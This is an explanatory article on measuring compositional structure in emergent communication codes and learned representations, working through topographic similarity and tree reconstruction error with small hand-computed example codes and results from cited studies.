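# Tree reconstruction error and topographic similarity: measuring compositional structure in learned codes and representations

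## What it means for a code or a representation to be compositional

A system of signs is compositional when it builds complex signs from reusable parts, so that anyone who knows the parts and how they combine can work out the whole. English is mostly compositional. Someone who knows *blue*, *red*, *circle* and *square* can understand *blue circle* and the other three colour-shape phrases without having met them before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard principle that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine its meaning.

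Linguists and philosophers developed the idea of compositionality for human languages and logic. Machine-learning researchers now ask whether the internal vectors and messages that neural networks learn are compositional too. Two measures quantify this. The language-evolution researchers Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby introduced topographic similarity in 2006, and Jacob Andreas introduced tree reconstruction error in 2019. Both start from an idea of parts and wholes that a simple game can illustrate.

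### The communication game

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a game in which a sender observes something and emits a signal that has no agreed meaning. A receiver acts on the signal, and both do well if the action fits what the sender observed. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, traces computer-science research on emergent language back to this game.

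*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple sender-receiver game. An object is a list of two to four attributes, such as colour and shape, each with between 4 and 100 possible values. The sender, a small recurrent network, takes the object as input and writes a fixed-length message, one symbol at a time, from a fixed vocabulary. The receiver, a second network, sees only the message and guesses the value of every attribute. The pair succeeds if the guesses match the object. The messages are noise at first, but training adjusts both networks. If training goes well, the pair develops an emergent code, which is a set of messages for a set of meanings that the networks arrive at without being taught a language.

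In another common version, the receiver picks the object from a set of candidates. *CtD* (2026) gives the example of finding a red triangle among objects of other shapes and colours. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) treats the two versions as ends of one scale, since choosing from every possible object amounts to reconstruction.

The number of candidates the receiver chooses from affects how precisely a code must distinguish objects. *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) had two instances of a language model, gpt-5.4-mini, play for 200 rounds over eight objects (red or blue, circle or square, small or large), with four candidates in each round. The models were not retrained and had only a record of earlier rounds to learn from. In the simplest condition, where they saw the last 20 rounds, the receiver chose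 correctly 66% of the time late in the game, compared with 25% by guessing. It did so even though, on average over three runs, three quarters of the objects shared their usual message with another object, because the four candidates often ruled out the other meaning. In a reconstruction game, the receiver has no candidates to help it interpret an ambiguous message.

We can learn little about how a code works from its success alone. The best players in the same experiment had a public table of signals that had worked before, and they reached 83% accuracy with a topographic similarity of about zero. Talebirad and colleagues interpret their code as a memorised lookup table.

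The usual reason for preferring a compositional code to a lookup table is that it can describe new combinations. If agents meet blue triangles and red circles in training, and blue circles only afterwards, a code with a piece for *blue* and a piece for *circle* already has the parts of the new message, unlike a list of unrelated messages. A compositional code also needs fewer entries: a hundred colours and a hundred shapes make 10,000 objects, which it can cover with 200 entries. Researchers expect such a code to be easier for a new agent to learn, and Peters and colleagues list protocols that people can interpret and machines can reuse among the field's goals. Whether compositional codes generalise better has to be tested, and experiments have supported the claim less strongly than the argument from new combinations would suggest.

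### Derivations, primitives and the condition

To measure whether a message reflects an object's structure, we first have to describe that structure. *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) uses trees called derivations. A derivation is either a primitive, which is a smallest part such as *blue* or *circle*, or a bracketed pair of derivations. A blue circle has the derivation ⟨blue, circle⟩, and a scene with a green square and a blue triangle has the derivation ⟨⟨green, square⟩, ⟨blue, triangle⟩⟩. The person doing the measuring supplies the derivation rather than extracting it from the network. They usually generated the objects, so they know how the objects are made up.

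The network itself is a function f from inputs to representations, which may be messages or vectors. The last ingredient is a composition function, written \*, which takes the representations of two parts and returns the representation of the whole. With these in hand Andreas states the condition, which he takes from the logician Richard Montague's work of 1970. For every input x whose derivation joins the derivations of x_a and x_b,

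f(x) = f(x_a) \* f(x_b).

The representation of a whole can depend only on the representations of its parts, and the same operation must always combine them. The representation of *blue* must be the same in a blue circle as in a blue square, so blue squares cannot have a special word of their own. When derivations are nested, the equation must hold at every branching node of the tree.

In the game, f maps an object x, which plays the role of the meaning, to a message f(x). This is the reverse of Montague's setting in linguistics, where f maps a sentence to its meaning.

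The equation excludes almost nothing unless we limit which operations can serve as \*. Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) list the usual candidates in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*. For strings, \* can be concatenation. In an artificial language from *Neural networks can understand compositional functions that humans do not* (2021), *red* is adaa and *box* is ccad, so *red box* is adaaccad. For vectors, \* can be addition. For sets, it can be intersection, so *blue circle* refers to the things that are both blue and circles.

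None of these works in every case. Korbak and colleagues give the example of *good cook*, which does not mean a cook who is also a good person. Addition ignores order and grouping, so a green square with a blue triangle gets the same sum as a green triangle with a blue square. Andreas switched to an operation that treats its two arguments differently for scenes with two objects.

### Two obstacles to applying the condition

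We can't check the equation directly on a trained sender because f(x_a) is missing. The sender's inputs are whole objects. It has never received *blue* without a shape, so there is no message for *blue* to put on the right-hand side. Linguists rarely have this problem because words come with the language, and they can show that a fragment of English is compositional by giving a lexicon and a grammar. With an emergent code, it is unclear what the lexicon is or whether one exists.

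The gap is common but not universal. In the ordinary colour-and-shape game, the parts never occur alone. In Andreas's image experiment, however, some of the visual concepts are single attributes and others are pairs, and in his experiment on two-word phrases, the single words have vectors too.

The other obstacle is that learned codes are usually only partly regular. One of the pairs that Andreas trained had to describe two objects at a time. When the first object was a red square, the sender wrote jbjj if the second was a blue triangle or a blue star, and jbbb if it was a blue circle or a blue square. The ending seems to sort the second object's shape into two classes. But this pattern disappeared when the first object was a red circle. The sender then wrote jeoo if the second was a blue triangle and jjjb if it was a blue square.

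Language models also develop partly ordered codes. In one experimental condition, Talebirad and colleagues gave each player a private notebook, and in every run at least one message position came to encode a single feature. Which features the positions encoded varied between runs, and no run at that message length and vocabulary size settled on a clean code for all eight objects.

An exact equation is a poor test for codes like these, because a code for 10,000 objects with a single irregular message fails it, just as a random code does. Chaabouni and colleagues criticize linguists' definitions for presupposing the primitives and the rules, and for being all-or-nothing when the task is to determine which of two emergent codes is more compositional.

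### Parts that are present and parts that are recoverable

So far "built out of parts" has covered two different situations, which the philosopher Tim van Gelder separated in a debate about whether neural networks could have structured representations. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that networks lacked them. Van Gelder replied in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989) that they had assumed one style of compositionality, when there are at least two.

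In concatenative compositionality, a complex representation literally contains its parts. For example, P and Q both appear in the logical formula (P&Q).

Functional compositionality is a weaker condition that requires only general and reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and for taking it apart again. The parts need not be visible in the whole. Van Gelder's example is Gödel numbering, which codes formulas as numbers. If the negation sign is 3 and P is 5, the formula "not P" becomes 2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944. Factorising 1944 always gives back the exponents 3 and 5, although neither numeral appears in 1944.

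Vectors inside a network are often of this functional kind. If you add a vector for *blue* to a vector for *circle*, the sum generally has no segment that is the *blue* vector, even when a simple calculation can recover it. Philosophers also disagree about whether a network must use such recoverable parts for them to matter.

Van Gelder's requirement is also stricter than Montague's equation in one respect, because it requires that the parts be recoverable from the whole. The equation requires only that the whole can be computed from the parts. A system that represents each sum by its result satisfies the equation, but it represents both 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 as 5, so the original numbers cannot be recovered.

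### Two small codes

Four meanings are enough to see most of this at work. Take two colours, two shapes and messages of two letters.

| Meaning | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| blue circle | ac | ac |
| blue square | ad | bd |
| red circle | bc | ad |
| red square | bd | bc |

Code A is a textbook case of a compositional code. If a means *blue*, b means *red*, c means *circle* and d means *square*, joining the colour to the shape gives all four messages correctly. These meanings are inferred, since no letter was ever sent on its own. The code is concatenative because the letter for *blue* appears in every message about a blue thing.

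Code B uses the same four messages but assigns them differently. The first letter gives the shape, a for circles and b for squares. The second letter depends on colour and shape jointly. It is c for a blue circle or a red square, and d for a red circle or a blue square. The two blue messages, ac and bd, have no letter in common, so no letter means *blue*, and no lexicon can reproduce this code by joining a piece for the colour to a piece for the shape.

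Code B still has structure, and a receiver can decode it perfectly. The first letter gives the shape. If the shape is a circle, c means blue and d means red; if it is a square, c means red and d means blue. A fixed procedure therefore recovers the colour even though no single letter stands for it, so Code B's treatment of colour is functional in van Gelder's sense. With only four meanings, though, the procedure is hardly shorter than a list of the messages and their meanings. Korbak and colleagues call codes of this sort entangled because they follow a rule, but single symbols depend on several attributes at once. Their example numbers the colours and the shapes, then sends the difference of the two numbers as one symbol and the sum as the other, both in modular arithmetic. In a holistic code, messages have meaning only as wholes, and they make theirs by drawing messages at random without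 repeats.

Whether Code B counts as compositional also depends on the derivations that the person measuring chooses. If they described the same four objects by shape and by membership in the set {blue circle, red square}, each letter of Code B would name one attribute, and Code A would be the entangled one. Few people would choose such an odd attribute, but the equation allows it, and a network may use attributes that its trainers would find odd.

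A reader can check by eye whether a code for four meanings is compositional, but not a code for 10,000. Topographic similarity is the rank correlation, over all pairs of inputs, between the distance separating two meanings and the distance separating their messages. It does not identify the parts. Tree reconstruction error is the average distance between a system's representations and the closest approximation that can be built by fitting a representation to each primitive and composing these along the derivations.

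## Computing topographic similarity

Topographic similarity is computed from whole meanings and whole messages, so it does not matter that the sender has no message for *blue* alone. Phrases that share part of their meaning tend to share part of their form, and topographic similarity measures how closely the two kinds of similarity match. Brighton and Kirby, in *Understanding Linguistic Evolution by Visualizing the Emergence of Topographic Mappings*, give the example of *large olive pike* and *large olive tench*. Someone who speaks no English can see that the phrases overlap and, from pictures, that the fish are alike, without knowing which word means *olive*.

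### The procedure

The computation starts with a list of meanings, each paired with the message the system produces for it. One then chooses a distance function for meanings, usually Hamming distance, and another for messages, usually Levenshtein distance.

Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two lists of equal length differ. A blue circle and a red circle are 1 apart, and a blue circle and a red square are 2 apart. Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of single-symbol insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. It applies to messages of unequal length, and a shift adds little to the distance. The strings abcd and bcda differ at all four positions, but their Levenshtein distance is only 2, because deleting the a at the front of abcd and inserting one at the end gives bcda.

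Next we list every pair of meanings and record both distances for each. Four meanings make six pairs, and n meanings make n(n − 1)/2. The table lists the pairs and their distances for the two small codes introduced earlier. Code A joins a letter for the colour to a letter for the shape, while Code B has a second letter that depends on both colour and shape.

| Pair of meanings | Meaning distance | Message distance, Code A | Message distance, Code B |
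|---|---|---|---|
| blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 (ac, ad) | 2 (ac, bd) |
| blue circle, red circle | 1 | 1 (ac, bc) | 1 (ac, ad) |
| blue circle, red square | 2 | 2 (ac, bd) | 1 (ac, bc) |
| blue square, red circle | 2 | 2 (ad, bc) | 1 (bd, ad) |
| blue square, red square | 1 | 1 (ad, bd) | 1 (bd, bc) |
| red circle, red square | 1 | 1 (bc, bd) | 2 (ad, bc) |

The score is the rank correlation ρ of the two columns, computed by Spearman's method:

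topographic similarity = ρ( d_meaning(x, y), d_message(f(x), f(y)) ), over all pairs x ≠ y.

Spearman's method replaces each distance with its rank and then takes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. Each tied value gets the average of the ranks the tied values occupy. Among the meaning distances, the four 1s occupy ranks 1 to 4 and get 2.5 each, while the two 2s occupy ranks 5 and 6 and get 5.5 each. Subtracting the mean rank of 3.5 leaves −1, −1, 2, 2, −1, −1. Code A's distances are identical to the meaning distances, so its correlation is 1.

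For Code B, the same steps give 2, −1, −1, −1, −1, 2. Multiplying the two columns entry by entry and adding gives −2 + 1 − 2 − 2 + 1 − 2 = −6. The squares in each column add to 12, so the score is −6/12 = −0.5. A negative score means similar meanings tend to get dissimilar messages. Here the two blue objects have messages with no letter in common, while a blue circle and a red square, which differ in both color and shape, have messages one letter apart. A later section covers other orderly codes that score badly.

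The score can also be positive when the messages leave out information. Suppose a sender writes a for anything blue and b for anything red. The message distances are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, and the score is +0.5, although no receiver could work out the shape. So the score should be read alongside the success rate, or at least the number of distinct messages.

If the sender writes the same message for everything, all the message distances are zero and the correlation is undefined. This happens with people too. In *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* (Carr, Smith and colleagues, 2016), each participant in a chain learned artificial words for triangles from the previous participant's answers. By the tenth generation, one chain used a single word, *mika*, for every triangle, and some of the structure scores near the end of that chain are undefined.

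The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of objects, from about 50 million pairs for ten thousand objects to about 500 billion for a million. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, had a million possible objects, so they sampled 1,000 at a time, computed the score on each sample and reported the mean.

### Where the measure came from

Brighton and Kirby simulated how a language changes as learners pass it on. Each meaning is a point in a square 100 units wide, and each signal is a point in another square of the same size, so a language is a mapping from one square to the other. Each agent stores a limited number of meaning-signal pairs from its predecessor. To express a new meaning, it finds the three nearest stored meanings and calculates a signal from their signals. The first language is random, but over the generations nearby meanings come to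 have nearby signals, which is what *topographic* refers to. Brighton and Kirby acknowledge that this result depends heavily on the learning rule, which already builds in the assumption that nearby meanings have nearby signals.

The signals in this model are points in a square and contain no words, so "compositional" means only that nearby meanings map to nearby signals. Brighton and Kirby call this a "rather crude characterization of language as a whole", but it makes compositionality a matter of degree.

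In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) applied topographic similarity to neural agents, crediting Brighton and Kirby with its definition. Their sender saw one of several hundred everyday concepts, such as *cat* or *sofa*, and the receiver had to find it among five candidates. Each concept was a list of 573 yes-or-no attributes, such as having a tail or being black.

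Lazaridou and colleagues used cosine similarity between these lists instead of Hamming distance. For yes-or-no lists, this is the number of attributes two concepts share, divided by the geometric mean of how many each one has. Cosine similarity is preferable here because the concepts have only about 11 of the 573 attributes each, so Hamming distance depends heavily on how many attributes a concept has. For example, two concepts with two attributes each and none in common differ at 4 positions, while two concepts with eleven each and five in common differ at 12. Hamming distance would therefore count the second pair as less alike, even though the first pair shares nothing. Cosine similarity is 0 for the first pair and 0.45 for the second.

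Cosine similarity rises as two concepts get closer, while Levenshtein distance falls as two messages get closer, so the correlation between them is negative for a well-ordered code. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore reverse the sign so that 1 remains the best possible score. Anyone comparing published scores should check whether each study correlated two distances or a distance with a similarity.

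Topographic similarity was low, at 0.13, 0.16 and 0.26 for messages of at most 2, 5 and 10 symbols, though all three scores were above chance on a permutation test. The receivers chose correctly in 92.0%, 98.2% and 98.5% of training rounds, respectively. The longest messages showed some visible order. In these, 32% of the mammals had messages that began with the same two symbols, and 36% of the vehicles shared a different opening. It is hard to say how good a score of 0.26 is, because concepts had eleven attributes on average and messages had at most ten symbols, so even an ideal code could not give every attribute its own symbol.

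The method only compares distances within one space to distances within another, so the two spaces can be of completely different kinds. Neuroscientists use the same method, called representational similarity analysis, for example to compare patterns of brain activity with the layers of a model. Lazaridou and colleagues used it to compare two networks. For 4,000 images, they computed the cosine between every pair of images in the sender's vision network and in a standard image-recognition network, then correlated the two lists. The correlation was between 0.6 and 0.7 in the first three layers of the sender's network. A correlation like this shows that two systems group inputs similarly, but not which features they group them by. Topographic similarity has the same limit when one of the systems is a code.

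### The choice of distances

The choice of distances can decide which of two codes comes out as more compositional. Guo's (2019) master's thesis, *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication*, gives a clear example. Guo trained agents to describe collections such as three As and two Bs. Order does not matter, so the meaning of a collection is its counts, here 3 and 2. In one game the receiver had to rebuild the collection, and in the other it had to select it from several.

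Guo scored four languages: one from each game, a compositional one written by hand, and a random one. In the compositional language, every number and every kind of object has its own symbol, so "4A2B" becomes wsyr. He measured the distance between meanings with either Hamming distance, which is the number of object counts that differ, or Euclidean distance, which also reflects how much they differ, so (4, 2) is √10 away from (1, 3). For messages he used either edit distance or a distance based on BLEU, a machine translation score based on the single symbols and adjacent pairs that two strings share.

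| Language | Hamming, edit | Hamming, BLEU | Euclidean, edit | Euclidean, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional, by hand | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Learned in the rebuilding game | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Learned in the selecting game | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Random | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The handwritten compositional language has a perfect score under Hamming distance but scores 0.24 under Euclidean distance, even though its messages are the same. It scores well above both learned languages under Hamming distance and below both under Euclidean distance. Guo trained the agents only once per setting, so the learned languages' exact scores might change on another run. The handwritten language's scores do not depend on training.

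The drop under Euclidean distance comes from the number symbols. One A with one B is zszr in the handwritten language, two As with one B is yszr, and four As with one B is wszr. Both of the larger collections are one edit away from the smallest, but their Euclidean distances from it are 1 and 3. Any language with arbitrary number words will show the same mismatch. In English, *two* is four edits from both *three* and *nine*.

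The language learned in the rebuilding game seems to reflect quantity more directly. Its message for five As and five Bs was wwww, for four As and five Bs hwww, and for three As and five Bs hhwh. No symbol stands for a particular number, but the messages change gradually as the counts grow, and Euclidean distance captures this kind of order.

BLEU causes a different problem. The strings 3A4B and 4A3B describe collections that differ in both counts, yet they contain the same four symbols. Their distance is 0.5 if we count distinct symbols and distinct adjacent pairs with equal weight, as Guo's formula does. The strings 3A4B and 3A5B differ in only one count, but their distance is 0.6. The collections that differ more therefore have the closer messages, although the language is perfectly regular.

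Either Hamming or Euclidean distance can be used for numbers, but each assumes something different about which inputs a good code should treat as alike. Hamming distance treats numbers as labels, while Euclidean distance treats them as amounts. Researchers need to choose their distances before seeing any scores, because otherwise they can too easily keep the pair that makes the code look best. Guo attributes the pairing of Hamming with edit distance to Brighton and Kirby, but their simulation used points, so the pairing is better justified by how well it suits attribute lists and strings.

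Raw edit distance also doesn't account for the length of the messages. Two ten-letter labels that differ in three letters are three edits apart, and so are two three-letter labels with nothing in common. *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure* therefore uses edit distances normalised for length. One common way to normalise is to divide by the length of the longer label, which gives 0.3 for the first pair and 1 for the second. The paper's experiments used ten languages that groups of people had invented to describe moving shapes, with structure scores from 0.09 to 0.85.

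### Why a perfect code can score below 1

A code scores exactly 1 only if message distance always rises with meaning distance and pairs equally far apart in meaning are also equally far apart in their messages. Many compositional codes, including English, fail the second condition. In the phrases *blue circle*, *blue square*, *red circle* and *red square*, replacing *blue* with *red* takes four letter edits, replacing *circle* with *square* takes five, and replacing both takes nine. In the order of the table above, the message distances are 5, 4, 9, 9, 4, 5, and their Spearman correlation with the meaning distances is 0.87.

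The loss comes entirely from the gap between four and five. Spearman correlation uses only the order of the distances, so the step from four edits to five counts as much as the step from five to nine. Pearson correlation, which uses the distances themselves, gives 0.98 for the same phrases. Some studies use Pearson, including the one on invented languages for moving shapes. Scores from the two methods are not interchangeable, even when the distances match.

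*Accelerating language emergence by functional pressures* also uses Pearson correlation, but calls the measure topological similarity and makes it a training objective. This may well produce more orderly messages. But because the agents were trained to reach a high score, that score is much weaker evidence that communication by itself leads to structure.

The ceiling can be a lot lower than 0.87. In 2026, *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* still used the usual Hamming and Levenshtein distances with Spearman correlation. In one of its two games, an object is a string of four letters from an alphabet of eight, and a message is twelve symbols long, each g or m. The obvious perfect code gives each letter its own block of three symbols, with mmm for x, mmg for q and ggg for b. Changing a final x to q then takes one edit and changing it to b takes three,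 though each changes exactly one letter of the object, and this perfect code scores only 0.497.

In the other game, an object has three letters from an alphabet of six, and a message has eight two-valued symbols. A separate block for each letter would take nine symbols, which is one too many. A code that fits treats the letters as digits of a base-six number and writes it in binary. If x, z, j, k, q and b are the digits 0 to 5, then kkz is 3 × 36 + 3 × 6 + 1 = 127, or 01111111, and kkj is 128, or 10000000. The two objects differ in one letter, but their messages differ in every symbol. Anyone who knows the rule can encode and decode all 216 objects without error, but the code's topographic similarity is 0.183.

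Because of these ceilings, the researchers report each learned code's score as a fraction of the perfect code's score on the same objects. In the game with room for blocks, the two language models settled on a code with a topographic similarity of 0.472. The perfect code scored 0.498 on the objects that had come up in play, so the fraction is 0.95. Reported alone, 0.472 would have looked like the score of a half-formed code. The researchers do not compare scores between the two games. They computed the score only after the prompts were final, so it played no part in selecting them.

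Dividing by the ceiling requires knowing the perfect code, which is easy in a game designed around one but much harder for Lazaridou's 573 attributes. The fraction can also exceed 1. In the base-six game, a sender could use three symbols for each of the first two letters and the remaining two symbols for the third. This code would confuse some objects, since two symbols cannot distinguish six letters, but it would very likely still score above the ceiling of 0.183. For that game, the researchers also directly measured how many messages followed a base-six rule.

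### Inputs without given attributes

In all of these cases the researcher could write the meaning down as a list of attributes or counts. Images come with such a list only if the researcher generated them. In a second study, Lazaridou and colleagues generated images with a physics engine, each showing a single object in one of eight colours and five shapes. The agents saw only pixels, but the researchers knew each image's floor colour, object colour, shape and position, and they measured the distances between meanings on these attributes.

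The receivers succeeded in 86% to 94% of training rounds across four versions of the game, and the topographic similarities were 0.13, 0.006, 0.07 and 0.06. In the version that scored 0.06, the code had five messages, which sorted the objects perfectly by colour. The meaning distance also covered shape, position and floor colour, which the messages did not encode. So a low score on a known list of attributes can mean either that a code is disorderly or that it systematically encodes only one of them.

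For photographs, researchers need a different way to measure the distance between meanings. Rita and colleagues trained agents on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and had the receiver choose from 1,000 candidates. They ran each image through ResNet-50, an existing image-recognition network, and used the cosine distance between the resulting vectors as the distance between meanings. They still used edit distance for messages.

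Rita and colleagues compared ordinary training with a version that kept the receiver from overfitting. When the agents trained on about 2,100 faces, this version raised their accuracy on new images from 0.39 to 0.69, but topographic similarity went from 0.32 to 0.30. With about 12,700 ImageNet photographs, accuracy on new images rose from 0.51 to 0.64 and topographic similarity went from 0.17 to 0.20, which is within the spread between runs. When the researchers replaced the network's distance with one that counts the labels two CelebA faces share, the scores fell to between 0.13 and 0.15 and again differed little between the two kinds of training.

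Rita and colleagues conclude that topographic similarity does not capture the structure of their agents' languages when the inputs are images. That may be right, but there may also have been little such structure to capture, and the agents may have got better at new images in some other way. The scores cannot distinguish these explanations because both distances came from outside the game, one from what ResNet-50 learned to tell apart and the other from what people chose to label. For example, a sender that consistently described the background and lighting could score near zero on the label-based distance.

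Researchers who work with people face the same difficulty. Carr and colleagues used random triangles, about 6 × 10¹⁵ of which were possible on their screen, so that participants would have to invent their own categories. Hamming distance doesn't work for these triangles because they have no discrete attributes to count. A researcher can compare them by size, position or orientation, but has to decide how to weight each one, and the participants may have judged similarity differently.

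## Fitting tree reconstruction error

Tree reconstruction error (TRE) searches for the best-fitting representations of the parts that topographic similarity leaves unidentified. The score is the error that remains, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

### The procedure

Andreas's procedure starts with choosing a distance function δ and a composition function \*. The distance δ compares two representations and should be 0 only when they are identical, and \* joins the representations of two parts. As with the compositionality condition, the score means little unless one restricts \*.

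Each primitive d_i then gets a vector η_i of the same shape as the system's own representations. These vectors are free, meaning that the search can set them to any values. They define an imitation of the system, written f̂, which follows the derivations:

f̂(d_i) = η_i for a primitive,

f̂(⟨d, d′⟩) = f̂(d) \* f̂(d′) for anything larger.

The search looks for the vectors that minimise the total distance between the system and its imitation, Σ δ(f(x), f̂(D(x))), where D(x) is the derivation of input x and the sum runs over the whole dataset. With the best vectors in place, the residual of a single input is

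TRE(x) = δ(f(x), f̂(D(x))),

and the TRE of the dataset is the average of these residuals. The average describes the system as a whole, and the single residuals help locate the inputs that break the pattern.

A low error is hard to achieve when a few parts form many combinations. Korbak and colleagues tested codes for 25 colours and 25 shapes, so a fit with addition has 50 free vectors to approximate 625 messages. If the messages are arbitrary, the error will nearly always be large.

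The fitted approximation depends only on the derivation, so two inputs with the same derivation get the same prediction. If a vision network gives two pictures of a blue circle different vectors, the prediction can't match both, and the difference counts as error even if the vectors otherwise combine colour and shape perfectly.

### Finding the best vectors

When the representations are vectors, and δ and \* are smooth enough to have slopes, Andreas finds the best parts by gradient descent, which starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly changes each number slightly in the direction that reduces the total distance.

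Gradient descent cannot fit messages made of letters directly, because there is no small step from *a* to *b*. Andreas therefore writes each letter as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary symbol, which is 1 for the symbol sent and 0 elsewhere. A message is a sequence of these vectors. He lets the fitted parts hold any numbers, so a part can contribute half a *c* to a position, or a negative amount. This makes gradient descent possible, and it can only lower the error, since the fit can still use whole letters. The fitted message need not be one that an agent could send.

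For δ he uses the l1 distance, which sums the absolute differences between corresponding entries of two lists. Between two real messages, the distance is 2 for every position where they differ, because the missing symbol and its replacement each add 1.

For the same task, Korbak and colleagues instead turn the fitted numbers at each position into probabilities for the possible symbols. Their penalty is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the symbol actually sent, and they train for 1,000 passes over the data. For a perfectly regular code, this penalty gets close to 0 but never reaches it, because the probability of the right symbol is always below 1. Their published formula also has a maximum where the procedure needs a minimum, which matters to anyone implementing it from the paper.

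When the composition function is addition and the distance is l1, the total distance is a convex function of the free vectors, so every local minimum is global and gradient descent can't get stuck at a poor one. This guarantee no longer holds when the composition function also has parameters to fit. If the search stops early or at a poor local minimum, the measured error is too high and the code looks less compositional than it is, so it is sensible to start the search from several points and keep the lowest error.

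### Two codes worked by hand

The two small codes from earlier are easy to fit by hand, with addition as the composition function and l1 as the distance. Code A sends ac, ad, bc and bd for a blue circle, a blue square, a red circle and a red square. We can represent *blue* as an *a* and *red* as a *b* in the first position, with the second position empty. We can represent *circle* as a *c* and *square* as a *d* in the second position, with the first position empty. The sums reproduce all four messages exactly, so the TRE is 0. Addition can replace concatenation here because the representation of each part covers both positions and can have one of them empty.

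Code B assigns ac, bd, ad and bc to the same four objects. The first letter depends only on shape, so the fit reproduces that letter exactly, with *circle* contributing *a* and *square* contributing *b*.

No additive fit can reproduce the second letter, which depends on colour and shape jointly. In any additive fit, the predictions for a blue circle and a red square must have the same sum as the predictions for a blue square and a red circle, because each pair contains each of the four parts once. In Code B, the messages for the first pair have two *c*s in second position, and those for the second pair have none. The fit must give both pairs the same number of *c*s, so it is off by at least 2 in total. The same argument applies to the *d*s, so the total error is at least 4 over four messages, or 1 per message.

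A fit that predicts half a *c* and half a *d* everywhere achieves this minimum, but so does one that predicts *d* every time.

| Meaning | Message | Residual if the fit is half *c*, half *d* | Residual if the fit is always *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue circle | ac | 1 | 2 |
| blue square | bd | 1 | 0 |
| red circle | ad | 1 | 0 |
| red square | bc | 1 | 2 |
| Average | | 1 | 1 |

The TRE of Code B is therefore 1, but the residuals of its four messages depend on which of the equally good fits the search finds. In the last column, two of the messages look perfectly regular and two look like exceptions, although all four follow the same rule. Anyone using individual residuals to find irregular items should check that they stay the same when the search starts from a different point. Squaring the differences before adding them removes the problem in this example, because half-and-half is then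 the only best fit.

To judge whether an error of 1 is large, we can compare it with the error of the best constant vector, which ignores the meanings. That vector is half an *a* and half a *b*, followed by half a *c* and half a *d*, and its error is 2 for either code. So the parts account for all of Code A and half of Code B. Statisticians call the leftover in Code B an interaction, because the effect of colour on the second letter reverses when the shape changes, so neither attribute has an effect of its own on that letter. Code B's topographic similarity of −0.5 does not show that one of its two letters encodes only shape.

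A raw residual has no fixed scale. Doubling every vector in a system doubles its error under the l1 distance, and longer messages can have larger errors. One of Andreas's trained codes, the partly regular one with messages such as jbjj, has a TRE of 2.96. Each wrong letter adds 2 to the error, so this is equivalent to about one and a half wrong letters out of four. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) divides the error by the error of a fit to randomly assigned attributes, on the grounds that some kinds of representation are easier to decompose than others regardless of the attributes.

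### When order matters

Addition ignores the order of the parts. This did no harm in Code A, where *blue* is always a colour and *circle* always a shape, but it rules addition out for scenes with two objects. For these, Andreas uses

θ \* θ′ = Aθ + Bθ′,

where A and B are matrices that the search fits along with the parts. They act on the positions of a message. They can move a symbol from one position to another, or weaken it, but they can't turn one symbol into another.

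For example, suppose a code names the four attributes in order, so that a green square with a blue triangle is gsbt. Each of the four parts is a single letter in position 1. Let A keep the contents of position 1 in place and move those of position 3 to position 2. Let B move the contents of position 1 to position 3 and those of position 3 to position 4. Both discard the contents of all other positions.

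Joining *green* to *square* leaves g in position 1 and puts s in position 3. Joining *blue* to *triangle* likewise leaves b in position 1 and puts t in position 3. The same rule then combines the two objects. Matrix A keeps g in position 1 and moves s to position 2, while B moves b to position 3 and t to position 4, which gives gsbt. Swapping the shapes gives gtbs. One pair of matrices works at both levels of the tree, and the TRE of this code is 0.

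The number language that Guo wrote by hand has the same form, and the fit just described reproduces it exactly for collections that contain both kinds of object. The language's topographic similarity depended heavily on how distance between meanings was measured. Tree reconstruction doesn't use that distance, but it needs a derivation, such as ⟨⟨4, A⟩, ⟨2, B⟩⟩ for four As and two Bs, and the person measuring can get that wrong too.

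### What an error of zero means

Andreas proves that TRE(x) is 0 for every input exactly when the compositionality condition, f(x) = f(x_a) \* f(x_b), holds. The proof is short. If the condition holds, use the system's own representations of the primitives as the fitted parts. The imitation then agrees with the system at every node of every tree, and nothing is left over. In the other direction, if nothing is left over, f and f̂ agree on every input, and so

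f(x) = f̂(⟨D(x_a), D(x_b)⟩) = f̂(D(x_a)) \* f̂(D(x_b)) = f(x_a) \* f(x_b).

Both halves of the proof rely on f(x_a), which is missing in the colour-and-shape game. Taken literally, the condition then has nothing to apply to, so Code B satisfies it by default even though its TRE is 1. Andreas avoids this problem in a statement just before the definition, where a sender is compositional if *some* assignment of representations to primitives reproduces its messages when composed along the derivations. In this form the result always holds, provided the search finds the true minimum, because an error of 0 means that such an assignment exists.

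More than one set of parts can fit a code exactly. Code A also has an exact fit in which *blue* is the whole message ac, *red* is bc, *circle* is nothing, and *square* is "add a *d* and remove a *c*". Blue plus square is then ac with its *c* replaced by *d*, which gives the correct message, ad. More generally, adding any vector to both colours and subtracting it from both shapes leaves every sum unchanged. Code A determines the difference between *blue* and *red*, which is an *a* in place of a *b*, but it doesn't determine either vector separately, so a fitted vector should not be treated as the system's word for *blue*.

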